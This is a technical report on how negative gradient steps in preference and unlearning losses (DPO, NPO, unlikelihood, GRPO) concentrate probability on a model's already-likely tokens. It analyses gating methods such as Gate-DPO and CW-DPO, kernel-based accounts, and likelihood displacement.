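When training first penalises "blue", the probabilities of the other tokens become less even relative to each other, although overall entropy rises and diversity seems to increase. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, prove that this loss of evenness is general. They leave out the target and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. A negative step on the logits lowers the entropy of this smaller distribution, and a larger step lowers it more, unless the remaining tokens all start with equal probability, in which case the entropy stays the same.

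Unlike the threshold, this result is exact for a step of any size. The step multiplies each share by exp(η p_i) and then divides it by a common total. Yeo and colleagues differentiate the entropy of these shares with respect to η and get

−Cov(log ν_i, p_i) − η Var(p_i)

Here ν_i is token i's share before the step, and the covariance and variance use the shares after it. The covariance can't be negative because tokens with larger shares also have larger probabilities, and a variance is never negative. The entropy of the shares therefore never increases with η.

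Before a training step that penalises "blue", the other four tokens split the probability not assigned to "blue" into shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The step raises the share of "grey" from 0.60 to 0.62 and shrinks the other three. The entropy of the four shares falls from 1.03 to 1.00, even though the entropy over all five tokens rises from 0.71 to 0.81.

The total entropy can rise while the entropy of the shares falls because the total has two parts. One is the uncertainty about whether the next token is the target, and the other is the entropy of the shares multiplied by 1 − p_y. Lowering "blue" from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the first part from 0.50 to 0.56. The second part also rises, because the weight on the shares' entropy grows from 0.20 to 0.25, which more than makes up for the drop in that entropy.

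One step hardly changes the shares of the probability outside the target here, but the change builds up as "grey" becomes more likely. After the seven penalties in the table, "grey" has 0.93 of that probability.

This limits Zhu and colleagues' argument that penalties preserve diversity. A penalty on a dominant token can let the model produce more varied text, but it can't make the model's choice among the other tokens more varied.

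### Steps too large for the formula

The threshold C(p) − p_y comes from a linear approximation of the rise in log Z. This approximation is already visibly inaccurate at η = 1. For the penalty on "green" in the peaked distribution, it gives "blue" a probability of 0.922 instead of 0.894 and "green" a probability of −0.006.

The estimated threshold, C(p) − p_y, is never too high. The exact threshold is the rise in log Z divided by η. Because log Z curves upward as the step grows, this rise is at least as large as the linear estimate. A token that the formula predicts will lose probability therefore loses it at any step size, but a token predicted to gain probability may also lose it.

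Before the fifth penalty on "blue", for example, "blue" is still a peak because its probability, 0.398, is above C(p), 0.364. The formula therefore predicts that all the other tokens gain probability and that entropy rises by 0.01. The actual step raises log Z by 0.07, slightly lowers the probabilities of "dark" and "green", and reduces entropy by 0.12.

As η increases further, the exact threshold rises toward the probability of the top token, so a single huge step raises only the top token's probability, whichever token it penalises. A peak is therefore a safe target only for small steps. With η = 50, one penalty on "blue" raises "grey" to 0.986 and lowers "clear", "dark" and "green" along with the target.

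The first-order formula is accurate only when the change in the logits is small. YSS and colleagues defend the formula on the grounds that learning rates are small in practice, but a small learning rate isn't quite sufficient. In the logistic regression that Ren and Sutherland analyse, the change in the logits depends on an effective step, η‖φ(x)‖², which is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector φ(x) that represents the input. If the vector has 1,000 entries of size about 1, a learning rate of 0.001 produces an effective step of about 1, as large as the steps in the examples above. At the same learning rate, an input with a longer feature vector receives a larger effective step and will show more squeezing.

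## How the loss function sets the size of the step

The size of the effective step also depends on the loss function. The common losses for making a response less likely all use the same negative step but multiply it by different weights. Only some of these weights shrink when the response is unlikely.

### One direction, different weights

At any one position in the rejected response, these losses depend on the logits only through the target's log-probability. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss L is therefore the gradient of log p_y multiplied by a weight:

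w = dL / d log p_y

Written for all logits at once, the negative step derived earlier is η(p − e_y), where p lists the probabilities of all tokens and e_y has a 1 at the target and a 0 everywhere else. A loss with weight w changes the logits by

Δz = η w (p − e_y)

The weight changes the size of the step but not its direction, so the earlier results still hold with ηw in place of η.

Gradient ascent minimises log p_y itself, which gives w = 1.

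The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p_y). Its derivative with respect to p_y is 1/(1 − p_y), and the derivative of p_y with respect to log p_y is p_y. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to log p_y is their product, w = p_y/(1 − p_y).

In DPO, each response has a value r = log(π/π_ref), where π is the whole response's probability under the model and π_ref is its probability under the reference copy. This value measures how far the response's log-probability has moved from its reference value. The loss is −log a, where a = σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected responses, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating the loss with respect to the rejected response's log-probability gives w = β(1 − a).

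Negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, drops the preferred response from the DPO loss and multiplies the rest by 2/β. The resulting loss is (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β), and its gradient is the gradient of log π multiplied by the weight w = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β).

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO multiply the advantage by p_y/p_old, the target's current probability divided by its probability under the model that generated the sample. When the advantage is −1, the loss and the weight both equal this ratio. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the same logit direction in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, but they write it with a proportionality sign, which leaves out the ratio.

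The table compares the weights for a one-token response that starts at a probability of 0.01. The last column shows the weight after that probability has fallen to 0.0001, assuming β = 0.1, the preferred response's probability has not changed, and p_old is still 0.01.

| Loss | Weight w | At the start | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p_y/(1 − p_y) | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
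| DPO | β(1 − a) | β/2 = 0.05 | 0.039 |
| NPO | 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β) | 1 | 0.77 |
| Policy-gradient ratio | p_y/p_old | 1 | 0.01 |

### Weights that ignore where the target started

DPO, NPO and the ratio losses each give a target the same starting weight whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.00001, because the current model and the comparison model are identical at that point. The weights depend on how far a response's probability has fallen since training began or since the last sample, so they don't make the step smaller for a target that was unlikely from the start. For such a target, nearly all of the top token's gain comes from bystanders.

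DPO's small starting weight of β/2 applies equally to the positive step and to every rejected token, so a larger learning rate cancels it.

The weight falls faster for long responses because r adds up the changes over all the tokens. If each of 100 rejected tokens becomes 20 percent less likely and the probability of the preferred response does not change, a rises from 0.5 to 0.90 and the weight drops from 0.05 to about 0.01. But the same weight applies to every token in the response, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.00001.

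In the ratio losses, the protection is also temporary. GRPO and its predecessor PPO usually stop penalising a token once its ratio falls below 0.8, a rule called clipping. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore fall to about 0.008 before the penalty stops. The next batch of samples resets p_old, so the weight returns to 1 if the token is sampled again. Chen and colleagues loosen the clipping limit for unlikely tokens when they want to lower entropy.

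Ren and Sutherland apply the same analysis to three other preference losses:

- IPO replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error around a target margin of 1/(2β). Its weight is 1/β − 2(r⁺ − r⁻), which reaches zero at the target margin and then changes sign. It starts at the same value for every response.
- SLiC has a weight of 1 until the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed factor, and 0 after that. It uses the model's current probabilities, so it can protect an unlikely rejected response from the start, but only if the preferred response is much more likely.
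- SPPO pulls each response toward its own target, at a fixed distance above or below the reference. The weight on the rejected response is k + 2r⁻, where k is a constant.

Differentiating the SPPO loss gives a negative step on the rejected response that starts with weight k and stops only when r⁻ reaches −k/2, which limits the total penalty. Ren and Sutherland describe SPPO as taking positive steps on both responses, but their formula has a sign error. They partly credit SPPO's stability to the absence of a large negative gradient.

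### What protection costs

Unlikelihood is the only loss in the table that keeps the step small from the start when the target is already unlikely. In the peaked distribution after "The sky is", one step penalizing "green" with η = 1 raises the probability of "blue" from 0.800 to 0.894 under gradient ascent, but only to 0.801 under unlikelihood.

When the target is likely, unlikelihood takes a larger step than gradient ascent, because its weight exceeds 1 once p_y exceeds 0.5. For "blue" the weight is 4, so one penalty lowers the token's probability from 0.800 to 0.556, compared with 0.750 under gradient ascent. All four other tokens gain probability.

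When a model trains on its own samples, it draws a text y with probability p_y, so a fixed penalty on each draw gives y an average weight of p_y. The unlikelihood loss gives nearly the same weight to unlikely text from a fixed dataset.

However, unlikelihood also barely lowers the probability of "green", from 0.0100 to 0.0098. Halving it takes about 60 steps with η = 1, whereas a single step of gradient ascent cuts it by four fifths. For a token that starts at 0.0001 in a similarly peaked distribution, halving takes about 6,000 steps. If that token begins a dangerous answer, a service that handles a million such requests would produce it about 100 times, and each training step would barely reduce that number.

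No choice of weight avoids this trade-off when the penalty acts alone on one set of logits. All the losses push the logits in the same direction, so small steps follow the same path through the possible distributions, and the weight sets only the speed. Under any of these losses, halving "green" in small steps raises "blue" to about 0.847 and lowers "grey" from 0.120 to 0.095. Unlikelihood has less effect on the other probabilities because it barely changes the target's. Avoiding the trade-off requires a change in the direction of the update, such as adding a positive step on another response.

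### A gate on the rejected response

*Gradient-Gated DPO* keeps DPO's pair of steps but weakens the negative one when the rejected response is already unlikely. The method, Gate-DPO, works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of each rejected token, given the prompt and the rejected tokens before it.
2. Summarise these probabilities in one number s. One version uses their geometric mean, and the other uses the 10th percentile, which picks up a few very unlikely tokens that an average could hide.
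3. Compute the gate g = σ(50(s − τ)), with τ = 0.10 for the mean and 0.005 for the percentile.
4. Replace r⁻ with g r⁻ in the DPO loss, treating g as a constant when computing the gradient.

The weight on the rejected response becomes gβ(1 − a), where a is computed from the gated margin. The gate takes effect from the first step because s is the response's current probability, not its change relative to the reference. For a one-token response with probability 0.01, the mean version multiplies the negative step by 0.011, which is close to the unlikelihood weight.

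The percentile version is much weaker. Its gate never falls below 0.44 because s can't be negative, while the mean version's gate can fall to 0.007.

The gate also strengthens the positive step. In DPO, a approaches 1 as the probability of the rejected response falls, which shrinks both steps. Gating slows the growth of the margin, so the preferred response keeps a larger weight, β(1 − a), for longer. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, the average weight fell by 43.5 percent during the measured part of DPO training, but by about 25 percent with either gate.

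The experiments cover four models (Pythia-410M, Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B) and two preference datasets (Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback). The table gives the average change in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The other baselines are DPO-Shift, which scales the rejected term by the same schedule for all examples, IPO, and Cal-DPO, which adds a term that pulls both responses toward fixed targets.

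| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Under plain DPO, the response made of the model's most likely tokens gained 5.85, as expected from squeezing. With gating, the preferred response rose instead of falling, and unrelated text fell much less, though some of that text is shuffled or random words, which there is little reason to preserve. Adding the rejected responses to the fine-tuning before DPO did not help here, as the preferred response still fell by 12.20.

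Much of the improvement may come from penalising the rejected response less. With either gate, the rejected response falls less than a third as far as under DPO. Cal-DPO, which has no gate, suppresses it by a similar amount and does almost as well on the preferred response. The mean gate protects unrelated text better than Cal-DPO does, but the percentile gate protects it slightly worse. The percentile gate averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* has no run with a constant factor of that size, so it is hard to tell whether the gate's choice of examples matters.

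With gating, the preferred response gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. How much gating helps is less certain, because plain DPO lowered the preferred response by 11.90 in the main comparison but by only 4.84 in a later sweep described as having the same training budget, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. On LLaMA-7B with Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the preferred response by just 0.06, so there was little decline for gating to prevent.

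The evidence about text quality is limited. For each of 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged which of two responses was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models' win rates ranged from 52.0 to 68.7 percent across 32 comparisons. With 30 prompts, chance alone moves such a rate by about 9 points, and the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* leaves human judgments, standard benchmarks and the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work. The effects of weak pressure on rare harmful answers would show up in that trade-off.

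### The gate in logistic regression

*Gradient-Gated DPO* also repeats Ren and Sutherland's demonstration with logistic regression, using 50 classes and then 1,000. It reproduces the squeezing effect when the penalty falls on a very unlikely class, which supports the claim that the softmax is enough to cause it.

The demonstration is weaker support for the gate because, with no positive step, a gated update is the same update with a smaller η. It preserves entropy by moving the model less.

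The gate in this experiment also differs from the one in the language models in that it compares logarithms, g = σ(50(log p_y − log τ)), with τ = 0.03 for 50 classes. In a flat distribution each class has a probability of about 0.02, so this gate would almost completely block the penalty in the one case where squeezing does not occur. This contradicts the paper's claim that the gate leaves normal training unaffected. The paper also reports a gate of about 0.38 for the very unlikely class, but the formula gives that value only for a probability just below 0.03.

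### A cooling weight for image captions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, propose a similar loss for vision-language models. They call rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely "easy negatives". They argue that DPO's factor 1 − a shrinks too slowly to protect against these, because a is often between 0.8 and 0.99, which leaves 1 to 20 percent of β. That range understates the problem, since an easy negative that was equally unlikely under the reference model contributes nothing to the margin, so a can start at 0.5.

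Their method, Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), multiplies r⁻ by

w_c = σ((ℓ + 3)/1)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the rejected tokens, −3 is the default threshold, and the 1 sets how sharply the weight changes. If s is the geometric mean probability, this equals s/(s + 0.05). The weight is thus one half at s = 0.05 and shrinks in proportion to s for very unlikely responses. The next table compares it with the mean version of Gate-DPO.

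| Geometric mean probability | Gate-DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Before this stage, CW-DPO fine-tunes the model on good captions with an extra penalty, λ max(0, C − NLL), where NLL is the negative log-probability of a bad caption. The penalty pushes a bad caption's probability down while the caption is still likely and stops once NLL reaches C. Zhang and colleagues say instead that the penalty keeps the model from suppressing bad captions too early. Because this negative step stops at C, it could still limit squeezing.

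The experiments use one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by slightly altering good ones. On COCO, a captioning benchmark, CW-DPO scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. The best baseline, PPO, scored 139.2, followed by DPO at 136.9 and supervised fine-tuning at 136.5. On MMMU, a set of questions about images, CW-DPO answered 74.6 percent correctly and DPO 71.1 percent.

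Zhang and colleagues also measured squeezing more directly, on 1,000 held-out examples. DPO often gave the top token more than 80 percent of the probability, while CW-DPO kept it around 50 to 60 percent. The share of probability that moved from the starting distribution (the total variation distance) was 0.45 for DPO and 0.15 for CW-DPO. According to the paper's description of this test, both models had the same first stage. But another comparison gives the same 0.45 for DPO after ordinary fine-tuning, so the first stage may account for part of the difference.

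The abstract credits the cooling weight as the main source of the gains, but the paper's own ablations, which remove one component at a time, point elsewhere:

| Version | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| Full CW-DPO | 142.6 |
| Constant in place of the cooling weight | 141.5 |
| No smoothed first stage | 137.6 |
| Extremely easy negatives left in | 137.4 |

Making the weight adaptive adds 1.1 points, and the first stage adds 5.0. The last row is the better evidence that very unlikely negatives do harm, although the cooling weight should already have neutralised most of them.

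Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's captions with rejected captions that the model itself produced by beam search, which looks for likely outputs. CW-DPO still beat DPO, by 140.8 to 135.5. They attribute the gain to more easy negatives, but captions from beam search should be fairly likely under the model, so the cooling weight would have had less to suppress. They did not test the method on other models or on text-only preference data, and none of their benchmarks measures how often the model produces rare harmful outputs.

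## From one set of logits to a network and whole responses

So far, a negative step has acted directly on one set of logits, so the loss could change the step's size but not its direction. In a network, a step changes the weights that produce the logits for every token in every context. The direction can therefore change too, and a penalty in one context also changes probabilities in others.

### Three factors in a one-step change

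Ren and Sutherland work out what one training step in a context u does to the prediction in a context o, which may be the same context or a different one. For a small step, the log-probabilities of all the tokens in o change by about

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in u. For a penalty on token y, −G(u) is the familiar p − e_y, with p taken from the prediction in u.
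- K(o, u) converts this push on the logits in u into a change in the logits in o.
- A(o) converts logit changes into changes in log-probability. It subtracts their average, weighted by the probabilities in o, from each of them. For a small step, this average is the rise in log Z.

K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column for every token. The entry for token i in o and token j in u is the inner product of the gradients of their logits with respect to all the model's parameters. If the entry is large and positive, a gradient step that raises j's logit in u also raises i's logit in o, and if it is zero, the step doesn't change i's logit. K therefore measures, token by token, how similar the two contexts are in terms of the model's gradients.

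The earlier examples used the simplest kernel. When a step acts directly on the logits, K is the identity matrix, so the push on each logit changes only that logit. In Ren and Sutherland's logistic regression, K is the identity times ‖φ(x)‖², which is why the feature vector only rescaled η.

A small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits illustrates the formula. A step that teaches the network to label one image "4" also raises the probability of "4" for other images of a 4 and, less strongly, for images of a 9, which look similar. Over many steps these effects add up, and the trained network gives "9" an unusually high probability on images of a 4.

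### How stable the similarities are

The formula covers one step, and K changes as the parameters change. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than assuming that K stays constant. A constant K is a good approximation for very wide networks with very small learning rates, but they consider that assumption too strong for fine-tuning a language model.

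Their direct evidence comes from the digits, where they computed K for 200 images, 20 of each digit, over 1,000 passes through the training data. They summarised each kernel by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After about 30 passes the norms still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most stayed roughly the same.

For a language model with 50,000 tokens, a single kernel K has 2.5 billion entries, and every pair of positions has its own kernel. Ren and Sutherland therefore tracked a lower bound on the size of K, computed by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of A and G. This bound stayed fairly steady for twelve types of response during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

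This support is rather indirect, because K can change a great deal while the lower bound stays steady. The norm also leaves out the signs of the entries, which affect where the probability goes.

### When the hidden state moves too

A language model's last layer computes each logit as an inner product, z_i = ⟨W_i, h⟩. The hidden state h is the vector the network computes for the context, and the unembedding W_i is a vector for token i that is the same in every context.

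Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a model in which the hidden state h is fixed and only the unembeddings are trained. A negative step then adds η(p_i − 1[i = y])h to W_i, the unembedding of token i, where 1[i = y] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The logit changes by η‖h‖²(p_i − 1[i = y]), which is the earlier logit update with step size η‖h‖².

Fine-tuning usually trains the earlier layers too, so the hidden state h also changes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this with the unconstrained features model, a simplification that treats each context's hidden state as a parameter that training can change freely. The paper uses this model to explain why preferred responses lose probability in DPO, but we can also use it to work out what a negative step does on its own.

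The gradient of log p_y with respect to h is W_y − W̄, where W̄ = Σ_j p_j W_j is the average unembedding, weighted by probability. A negative step therefore adds η(W̄ − W_y) to h, which moves it away from the target's vector and toward those of the likely tokens. Multiplying out the new W_i and the new h, and dropping a term in η², gives

Δz_i ≈ η‖h‖²(p_i − 1[i = y]) + η⟨W_i, W̄ − W_y⟩

The part with ‖h‖² is the squeezing term. The other part, which can be called the geometry term, favours tokens whose vectors resemble those of the likely tokens and differ from the target's. A token's own probability has little effect on this term except through W̄.

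(The dropped term is η²(p_i − 1[i = y])⟨h, W̄ − W_y⟩. It is proportional to the squeezing term, and it adds to the squeezing when the target's logit is below the weighted average logit.)

The two terms often agree. If the top token has nearly all the probability, W̄ is almost equal to W_top, and the geometry term for the top token is about η(‖W_top‖² − ⟨W_top, W_y⟩). This is positive whenever W_top and W_y have the same length and are not identical. But another token gets a larger boost if its vector has a larger inner product with W_top − W_y than W_top does.

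In any network, a small enough step still lowers the target's probability, and log p_y drops by about η times the squared length of its gradient. However, the top token is no longer guaranteed to gain probability, nor are the non-target tokens guaranteed to keep their order.

### An example in which the top token loses

The following two-dimensional example was made up for this report, and its vectors do not come from a trained model. It uses the three tokens from the start, with "green" as the target and η = 0.1. The hidden state is (1, 0), so each token's logit is the first coordinate of its unembedding, and the second coordinate does not affect the starting probabilities.

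| Token | W_i | Squeezing term | Geometry term | Before | After training W only | After training W and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (2, 0) | +0.067 | +0.315 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.655 |
| grey | (1, −2) | +0.024 | +0.619 | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.311 |
| green | (0, 2) | −0.091 | −0.462 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.034 |

When the step updates only W, "blue" gains probability and "grey" loses it, as in ordinary squeezing. When the step also updates h, "grey" gains all of the freed probability and "blue" loses a little. This happens because the vector for "green" points up and the vector for "grey" points down, so moving the hidden state away from "green" moves it toward "grey".

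If "grey" had the vector (1, 2) instead, on the same side as "green", all the starting probabilities would be the same. But the same step would lower "grey" to 0.177 and raise "blue" to 0.774, which is much stronger squeezing than when the hidden state is frozen.

The Frobenius norm of K does not distinguish them either. In this model, the entry for tokens i and j is ⟨W_i, W_j⟩, plus ‖h‖² when i and j are the same token. Flipping the sign of the vector for "grey" only changes its inner product with "green" from −4 to 4, and the norm stays the same because it squares each entry. So a stable norm, which Ren and Sutherland checked for the digits, would not be enough to predict which token gains.

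The effect of the step also depends on the relative lengths of h and the unembeddings. Doubling h and halving every unembedding leaves the logits unchanged but makes the squeezing term four times as large and the geometry term a quarter as large. After this rescaling, with "grey" back on the side opposite "green", the step raises "blue" to 0.719 and lowers "grey" to 0.240.

In a real network, h cannot change independently, because the earlier layers also compute the hidden states of all other contexts. The formula therefore shows that the geometry of the unembeddings can override squeezing, but not how often this happens.

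### One negative step per position

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so penalising a response of twenty tokens means taking twenty negative steps at once. The context for each step is the prompt and the rejected tokens before that position. Ren and Sutherland extend their formula to responses by summing the contributions of all the positions, each with its own kernel.

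This requires teacher forcing, where the model computes the loss on the tokens of a given response instead of generating its own. Ren and Sutherland exclude reinforcement learning unless the implementation uses teacher forcing. GRPO fits because the sampled answers are already fixed text when the model is updated.

If a step in one context had no effect on any other, penalising a response would change an alternative's token probabilities only up to and including the first token where the two differ. After that token, the alternative's contexts do not occur in the penalised response.

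Much of the squeezing would also happen in contexts the model rarely reaches. If a rejected response from another source begins with a token of probability 0.0001, the model reaches the contexts after that token about once in 10,000 samples. The distributions in those contexts could become extremely peaked with almost no effect on what the model normally writes.

Even where squeezing matters, it may not favour the most likely response. For example, a model might answer a question about the weather in two tokens. The first token is "It" with probability 0.55, "Sunny" with probability 0.40, or "Purple" with probability 0.05. After "It", the next token is "is" with probability 0.5. After "Sunny", it is "today" with probability 0.9.

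| Response | Before | After a penalty on a response that starts with "Purple" |
|---|---|---|
| It is | 0.275 | 0.304 |
| Sunny today | 0.360 | 0.342 |

"Sunny today" is the most likely response, but "It" is the most likely first token. A negative step on "Purple" with η = 1 raises the probability of "It" to 0.607 and lowers that of "Sunny" to 0.380. The most likely response therefore loses probability, even though squeezing occurs at the first position exactly as proved.

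The most likely tokens may not make a good response. Ren and Sutherland point out that squeezing reinforces whatever the model favoured before the penalty, and suggest this may be why models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

To find the missing probability, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Each prediction is based on the preceding text of the preferred response, not on the top tokens chosen at earlier positions, so the model would not necessarily write the string these tokens form. A rise in this total means that the distributions along the preferred response have become more peaked, but it doesn't mean that the model is concentrating its probability on one particular response.

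### Treating whole responses as one softmax

In its appendix, *SPS* simplifies the step from tokens to sequences by treating every possible response as one entry in a single softmax, with the response's log-probability as its logit. It then lowers the logit of the penalised response, renormalises, and concludes that nearly all other responses become less likely while the most likely one becomes more dominant.

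The calculation repeats the mistake in the appendix's proof for tokens. It changes only the penalised response's logit, which in fact makes every other response more likely by the same factor. This factor is almost exactly 1 when the penalised response is very unlikely, as the appendix assumes.

A proper gradient step on this softmax would raise the logit of each other response by η times its probability. The two guarantees from Ren and Sutherland would then apply to whole responses, and the most likely response would always gain probability. But a language model has no separate score for each response that training could adjust. It computes a response's probability from next-token distributions, and responses that begin the same way share some of these distributions.

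The assumption wrongly implies that "Sunny today" must gain in the weather model. It also greatly understates squeezing in long responses. If the top token has a probability of 0.8 at each of twenty positions, the response made of these tokens has a probability of about 0.012, so with η = 1 its logit in the big softmax would rise by only about 0.012. But a negative step on a rare token at one of these positions raises the top token's logit there by 0.8.

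Unless each response is a single token, the error prevents the sequence-level version from serving as the theory behind the claim in *SPS* that squeezing narrows the range of answers in reinforcement learning. The claim may still be true, but experiments would have to test it.

### Leaks into other contexts

Contexts do affect each other in a real network. The unembeddings alone are enough to cause this. If a negative step on y in a context with hidden state h changes W, the logits in another context with hidden state h′ change by

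Δz′_i = η⟨h, h′⟩(p_i − 1[i = y])

The probabilities p_i still come from the context where the penalty was applied. So if the inner product is positive, the leak raises the tokens that were likely in that context, whether or not they make sense in the new one.

For example, suppose a negative gradient step penalises "green" after "The sky is", with the peaked distribution used earlier and η‖h‖² = 1. Suppose also that ⟨h, h′⟩ is half of ‖h‖², and that after "The grass is" the model gives "green" a probability of 0.80, "dark" 0.12, "clear" 0.05, "grey" 0.02 and "blue" 0.01. In this second context, where "green" is right, the step lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises that of "blue" from 0.01 to 0.021.

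The threshold for bystanders changes as well. Writing q for the probabilities in the other context, a small step with a positive inner product changes the log-probability of a non-target token there by

Δ log q_i ≈ η⟨h, h′⟩(p_i + q_y − Σ_j p_j q_j)

If the two contexts are the same, the sum is C(p) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If they differ, the sum measures how much the two predictions overlap. After "The sea is", where "blue" may again be the top token, the overlap is large and the leak produces the squeezing effect. After "The grass is", the overlap is 0.02 and q_y is 0.80, so every token except "green" gains probability.

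The inner products usually seem to be positive. When Razin and colleagues compared the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses in Llama-3-8B, more than 99 percent of the inner products were positive.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments also show effects on text outside the training data. During DPO, rephrasings of the rejected response lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, although the model was trained on neither. During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answer to one training question became more likely as a reply to other questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest this contributes to hallucination, since the model may answer one question with material from another.

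Leaks can also help explain why strings of random words become less likely. Ren and Sutherland discuss this for supervised fine-tuning, where they expect K between such strings and normal text to be very small. They argue that a general downward pressure causes the fall, since the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

That explanation conflicts with their own formula, in which a K of zero means no change. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one because each next-token distribution does, so a random string has to lose probability only where it branches off from the text that gained. Their lower bound on K was large for random strings, especially late in training, so K cannot have been small.

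For negative steps, the formula with q suggests a possible cause of the fall. Even after a few random words, a model probably gives some probability to common continuations such as "the" or a comma. These are often likely in the penalised context too, so the two predictions overlap and the leak favours the common tokens. The next random word has almost no probability in either context, so its probability falls if the overlap is larger than the rejected token's probability after the random words. Ren and Sutherland did not isolate this mechanism in an experiment, and in a full network the movement of the hidden states could strengthen or reverse the effect.

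## Preference training: why preferred responses can also lose probability

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely, even though it takes a positive step on that response and a negative step on the rejected one. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss decreases.

The preferred response can lose probability while the DPO loss improves, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 25, the gap grows by 15 and the loss improves. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic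 if they are much worse.

Squeezing is one proposed cause of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues propose another, in which the preferred response loses probability because the model represents the preferred and dispreferred responses too similarly.

### The falls that Ren and Sutherland measured

In 2024, Ren and Sutherland ran their experiments on six small models, including four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 randomly chosen preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then with DPO. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response.

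During DPO, the preferred response lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings, which were not directly pushed up, while the rejected response lost probability faster than its own rephrasings. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses kept growing, which is the goal of DPO. But almost every tracked response lost probability, and much faster than during supervised fine-tuning with a similar learning rate. Ren and Sutherland argue that a penalty on the rejected response should affect other responses too weakly to cause such a broad fall by itself.

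The exception was the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, which rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). The preferred response's log-probability had risen by less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. For a response of 100 tokens, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the typical top token's probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

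This total is computed along the text of the preferred response, so it would equal that response's own log-probability if each of the response's tokens were the model's most likely token at its position. The total rose while the preferred response's log-probability fell, so at some positions the model must have shifted probability toward tokens other than the preferred response's.

However, squeezing happens first in the contexts where training applies the penalty, which are those of the rejected response. Once the two responses differ, their contexts differ too, so the total mostly measures the penalty's effect on contexts where it was not applied. Computing the same total along the rejected response would test for squeezing more directly.

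Ren later computed the total along strings of random words, and it rose there as well. This supports the idea that DPO sharpens the model's predictions in general, but squeezing isn't the only possible reason. If training made all the hidden states longer, for example, it would multiply all the logits by the same factor and sharpen every prediction.

Ren and Sutherland also found that the preferred response fell faster when the model had gone through more supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

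### In a shared context, squeezing cancels

The squeezing explanation has a problem when the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text. Let s be the step size multiplied by DPO's weight, which is the same for both responses. If the hidden state is fixed and has length 1, the two steps change the logits by

positive step on y⁺: s(e_{y⁺} − p)

negative step on y⁻: s(p − e_{y⁻})

sum: s(e_{y⁺} − e_{y⁻})

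The p term in the negative step causes squeezing, and the positive step cancels it exactly. The preferred token's logit rises by s, the rejected token's falls by s, and the others don't change. The preferred token's logit therefore rises relative to every other token's, so its probability rises for any step size.

The peaked distribution after "The sky is" shows the difference. Suppose "grey" is preferred, "green" is rejected and s = 1.

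| Token | Before | Negative step on "green" alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.800 | 0.894 | 0.667 |
| grey | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.272 |
| clear | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| dark | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| green | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The negative step alone nearly halves the probability of "grey". With both steps, the probability of "grey" more than doubles and that of "blue" falls. "Blue" stays exactly 16 times as likely as "clear", so the gaps between the bystanders no longer widen.

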